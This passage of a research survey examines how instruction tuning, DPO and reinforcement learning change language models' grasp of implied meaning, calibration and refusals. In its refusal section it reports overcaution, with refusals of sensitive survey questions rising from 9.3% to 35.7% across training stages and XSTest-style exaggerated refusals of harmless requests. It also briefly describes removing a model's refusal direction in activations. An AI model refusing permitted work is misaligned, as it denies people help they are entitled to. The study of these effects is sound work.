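Base models have since improved a lot. When Yu and colleagues ran the same test on newer ones, the base version of AI2's open model OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%, compared with 57.7% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the original study. The exchanges have been public for years, so the newer models' training data may include some of them. Still, pretraining alone now seems enough for models to recover many simple implicatures. Ruis and colleagues had thought this might happen only at a much larger scale.

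### Explaining a speaker's choice of words

ALTPRAG, the dataset that Yu and colleagues built in 2025, covers the training stages much better. It includes the example of the colleague who answers a question about the gym either frankly or with a joke. Each of the 650 checked items appears twice, once for each reply, making 1,300 in total. For each reply, models have to explain what the speaker meant and when someone would prefer it to the other one. Both gym replies convey that the speaker is going, so judging how plausible that is wouldn't help a model tell them apart.

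Yu and colleagues tested 22 models. Eighteen were the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained (DPO) versions of six models, and four were Qwen3 base models. GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 against a reference answer. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while DPO versions generally got 8 or more. GPT-4.1 also compared explanations from different versions of the same model. The table shows how often the later version won.

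| Model | Instruction-tuned against base | DPO against instruction-tuned | DPO against base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% | 90.1% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% | 85.8% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% | 89.0% |

The DPO versions beat their base versions 80% to 90% of the time. Instruction tuning alone usually helped too, but the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 32B beat its base version only 43.2% of the time and lost 56.7%. Llama 70B, the other large model, also gained less from instruction tuning than Llama 8B did. Large base models may have less to learn from instruction tuning, though two models are weak evidence.

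One item illustrates the change. A painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother replies either "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of OLMo-2 7B correctly explained the first reply as willingness to help, but wrongly added that the second didn't necessarily offer to move the ladder. The instruction-tuned version avoided this mistake by not interpreting the second reply. The DPO version discussed both and added that the first makes the speaker seem more proactive.

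### Understanding or polish?

GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and GPT-4.1 judged the responses, so a model might win by writing the kind of thorough, tactful paragraph typical of chat models. Some wins seem to have happened this way. In one item, an instructor tells a nervous skydiver, "Don't worry, we've double-checked it. You're in safe hands." The instruction-tuned and DPO versions of a Llama model both explained this as reassurance. The DPO version won because it also mentioned professionalism, as the reference did.

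Yu and colleagues checked GPT-4.1 against two trained annotators on 150 single explanations and 150 pairs. On single explanations, the rank correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85 for base and instruction-tuned models and 0.65 for DPO models. On pairs, agreement measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.56 for base against instruction-tuned, 0.73 for instruction-tuned against DPO, and 0.67 for base against DPO.

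So the results aren't just a quirk of GPT-4.1. But people can also prefer polished explanations, and agreement between judges can't correct a reference answer that favours one style. Style can't affect the yes-or-no test, so it would have been a good check, but Yu and colleagues published results on it only for base models.

Incoherent answers don't explain the gap in scores, because GPT-4.1 marked them invalid and the researchers excluded them. This probably made the base models look better. A bigger limitation is that AI2 developed all the tuned versions, using the same data and methods (called Tülu 3) for both the OLMo-2 and Llama models. The six rows are therefore closer to one training recipe tried on several models than to six independent results.

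ALTPRAG also has little to do with deception. Its results are good evidence that tuning doesn't generally make models worse at inferring what speakers want to convey, but a model could get better at explaining jokes and polite replies while becoming too trusting of liars.

### Training on implied meaning

Developers don't usually choose tuning data to teach models about implied meaning, but some researchers have tried data made for this purpose. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) built about 66,000 examples around indirect answers, such as replying "Can birds fly?" to "Can you make a cake?" to mean yes. Each example included the right label with reasoning that supports it, and a wrong label with plausible but mistaken reasoning. Training three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on the reasoning as well as the labels raised accuracy by 11.12 percentage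 points over training on labels alone.

That figure compares two kinds of special training, so it doesn't measure the gain over a model that had neither. Training models to imitate the good reasoning worked better than preference training in most cases, and adding reasoning to DPO slightly lowered the score of one model, Gemma 2. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the good reasoning, while the bad reasoning came from 50 templates by a linguist, so a model could learn to prefer one style without learning much about implicature.

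Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, had models produce their own training material:

1. The model writes short situations, each with a question about what someone meant, and discards the half that it rates as least sound.
2. It answers the rest using a script that tells it to compare what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. It keeps the answers that it judges correct.
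3. The researchers train it on those answers with the script removed, so that it learns to make the comparison unprompted.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for further answers that it judges correct.

The comparison in step 2 is the same one that the rational speech act model expresses in numbers. To test whether it mattered, Park and colleagues also trained a version with a general instruction to think about the implied meaning. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, an already tuned model:

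| Test | Before | General instruction | Comparison script | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stories from Hu and colleagues | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no test from Ruis and colleagues | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Metonymy (such as "the crown" for a monarch) | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The average gain was 5.5 points, but training with the general instruction also produced 3.0 of those points. In three further runs, the average gain was 4.9 points. The comparison therefore seems to help, but its extra benefit on the stories (1.2 points) is well within the margin of error. The model's self-judging is also imperfect, matching people's verdicts on only 80 of 100 answers.

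On the stories, training reduced missed intentions from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but it did not reduce unsupported inferences. It taught models to look for an implied meaning but did not make them better at noticing when the evidence for one was weak.

It also barely changed factual judgement. Qwen3-14B's score on TruthfulQA, the misconceptions test that DEFABEL took its topics from, went from 55.8% to 56.0%. A model can evidently get better at reading intent without getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

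Other attempts have had mixed results. Park and colleagues adapted Sravanthi and colleagues' method to Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on the yes-or-no test, whose questions had helped to produce the training data, but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on the stories. In Kang and colleagues' work on mock politeness, DPO lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. Imitating an expert's explanations raised Qwen3-8B from about 37% to 62% on unseen episodes, but most of this gain didn't depend on the explanations. The model still reached about 56% when the training data kept the format and the correct answers but had placeholders instead of the reasoning.

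By contrast, *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that imitation did little for questions about characters' mental states and sometimes lowered scores. Reinforcement learning did 3.6 points better than imitation on questions about intention. How well each method works seems to depend heavily on the data and the task, so the large gains from DPO on ALTPRAG may not carry over to other kinds of preference training.

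### Do tuned models expect people to behave too well?

Some weaknesses exist before any tuning, so alignment training can't have caused them. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), the base version of OLMo-2 13B had to predict which of two places matched a character's belief about where something was. It was right 64% of the time when the belief was true but only 49% when it was false, no better than guessing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) even reports evidence that instruction tuning improves models' internal representations of beliefs.

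The clearest sign of harm comes from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared how well 120 base models and tuned versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in games. In one game, about persuasion, the models had to predict whether a buyer would buy a product. In each of 20 rounds, a seller who profits from every sale learns whether the product is good and sends the buyer a message, and the buyer then decides.

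Base models did better in 32 of the 36 persuasion pairs that passed the researchers' quality filters, and in 213 of 235 comparisons across all four kinds of game. They still won five times as often as tuned models when both got the same plain-text prompt, so prompt format doesn't fully explain their lead. In the persuasion game, base models won 14.5 times as often as tuned ones when the seller knew the product's quality, and so could lie about it, compared with 2.3 times as often when the seller didn't know.

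Tuned models did better at predicting first-round decisions, single-round games and choices between lotteries. In the single-round games, their predictions were closer to the textbook game-theory solution. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning shifts models towards predicting how people are supposed to behave, which makes the models worse at predicting bluffing and retaliation.

If so, tuned models might also be too charitable when they read a dishonest message. But the models weren't asked what the seller was trying to do. A base model could predict a buyer's choices well by continuing the pattern of earlier ones, without judging whether the seller was lying. The study also can't show whether instruction training or preference training is responsible, because its tuned models had typically gone through both.

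### Refusing a request without misreading it

A model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program, may have mistaken a harmless question for a violent one, or it may have understood the question and refused anyway. *XSTest* (2023) provides prompts for finding this kind of exaggerated caution, but a refusal alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the question.

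Asking models to classify messages is more informative. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models this way on several datasets, including XSTest, and describes the tuned models' performance as strong and consistent. But the base and tuned models got different prompts, so the results don't isolate the effect of tuning.

In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) compared training stages. They gave models questions from opinion surveys in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these questions, 29 were on sensitive subjects such as domestic violence and gay rights. A score of 1 means an answer matches a country's average response, and 0 means it is as far away as possible.

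| Version of OLMo-3 32B | Sensitive questions refused | Score on those it answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After instruction tuning | 9.3% | 0.60 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.67 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 35.7% | 0.67 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled, but the remaining answers didn't get worse. When models refused, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers. Across the models tested, these probabilities predicted the survey results slightly better than the answers models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690). The researchers conclude that safety training mostly blocks answers and leaves the underlying knowledge intact.

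That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because models refused to answer some questions more often than others. They may have refused most often on subjects where nearly everyone in a country agrees, which makes the answer easy to predict. The researchers got better evidence by removing the direction in the activations that controls refusal, after which the model gave the answer it had already encoded.

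These questions are about public opinion, so they don't test whether a model can infer what a particular speaker means. But they show why researchers shouldn't count refusals as misreadings. A model that declines to discuss a racist pamphlet quoted by a historian may still correctly infer that the historian condemns it. Researchers could check by comparing the probabilities that each version of the model gives to "the writer agrees with this" and "the writer is quoting this to criticise it". The extra refusals don't seem to be an unavoidable result of tuning. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the sensitive questions and refused hardly any more of them than of the harmless ones.

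### Losing a sense of doubt

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and taking the share with the most common meaning. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly worse. Across many other models, tuned versions were typically overconfident.

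They explain this by what each kind of training penalises. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model is 70% confident in one that is right only 60% of the time. Training on text penalises the model by −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the right answer:

- at 70% confidence, the average penalty is 0.6 × −ln 0.7 + 0.4 × −ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696;
- at 60% confidence, it is 0.6 × −ln 0.6 + 0.4 × −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673.

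The model therefore does best when its confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose instead that training gives one point for each right answer, and that the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. Choosing that answer 60% of the time earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while choosing it every time earns 0.60, so training pushes the model towards certainty. DPO uses people's or models' preferences instead of points for right answers, but it also lacks the penalty that keeps confidence in line with accuracy.

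Tuning can also make answers depend more on how someone words a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that wording affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. The chat version had gone through both instruction and preference tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Both studies used questions with correct answers, such as trivia. Overconfidence could matter more for implied meanings, because they often have several reasonable readings. In the Wavelength game, for example, even a strong model's guesses clustered where people's varied, which might have the same cause.

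### An experiment to separate the explanations

These studies link three effects to particular training stages. On ALTPRAG, explanations of intent usually improved with instruction tuning and always improved with DPO. Refusals rose during the stages after instruction tuning, and overconfidence appeared with DPO. Only the first effect concerns what a speaker meant, and none of the studies measured intent and plausibility on the same texts.

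To do that, researchers could run the fair comparison described earlier, which asks whether a claim is true and, separately, whether its writer believes it, on the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of one model. Answers to the second question would show how far each version's verdicts depend on the writer's belief (the effect of belief) and on the facts (the effect of truth). The explanations predict different changes from the base version to the tuned ones:

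| Explanation | Effect of belief | Effect of truth | Share called honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning makes models rely on plausibility | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Pretraining makes models rely on plausibility | Little change | Already large in the base version | Little change |
| Tuning makes models trust everyone | Falls | Falls | Rises |
| Tuning improves the reading of intent | Rises | Stays small or falls | Little change |

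Answers to the first question would show whether a rising effect of truth simply reflects better knowledge of the facts.

To test the base version fairly, researchers should compare the probabilities of the possible answers, include a few examples to make the format clear, and try every version with both plain text and a chat format. They should record refusals separately. They would also need many texts, because with 804, the size of the English DEFABEL collection, the margin of error on a change in either effect could be as large as 0.10.

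Even a clear result wouldn't show which part of the tuning was responsible. One possible cause is rewarding factually correct answers, which researchers could test by giving two copies of the same instruction-tuned model different preference training. For the first copy, the preferred answer in each comparison would usually be the more factually accurate one. For the second, both answers would be equally accurate and differ only in tone or clarity. If the effect of truth on judgements of honesty rose only in the first copy, rewarding accuracy would be the likely cause.
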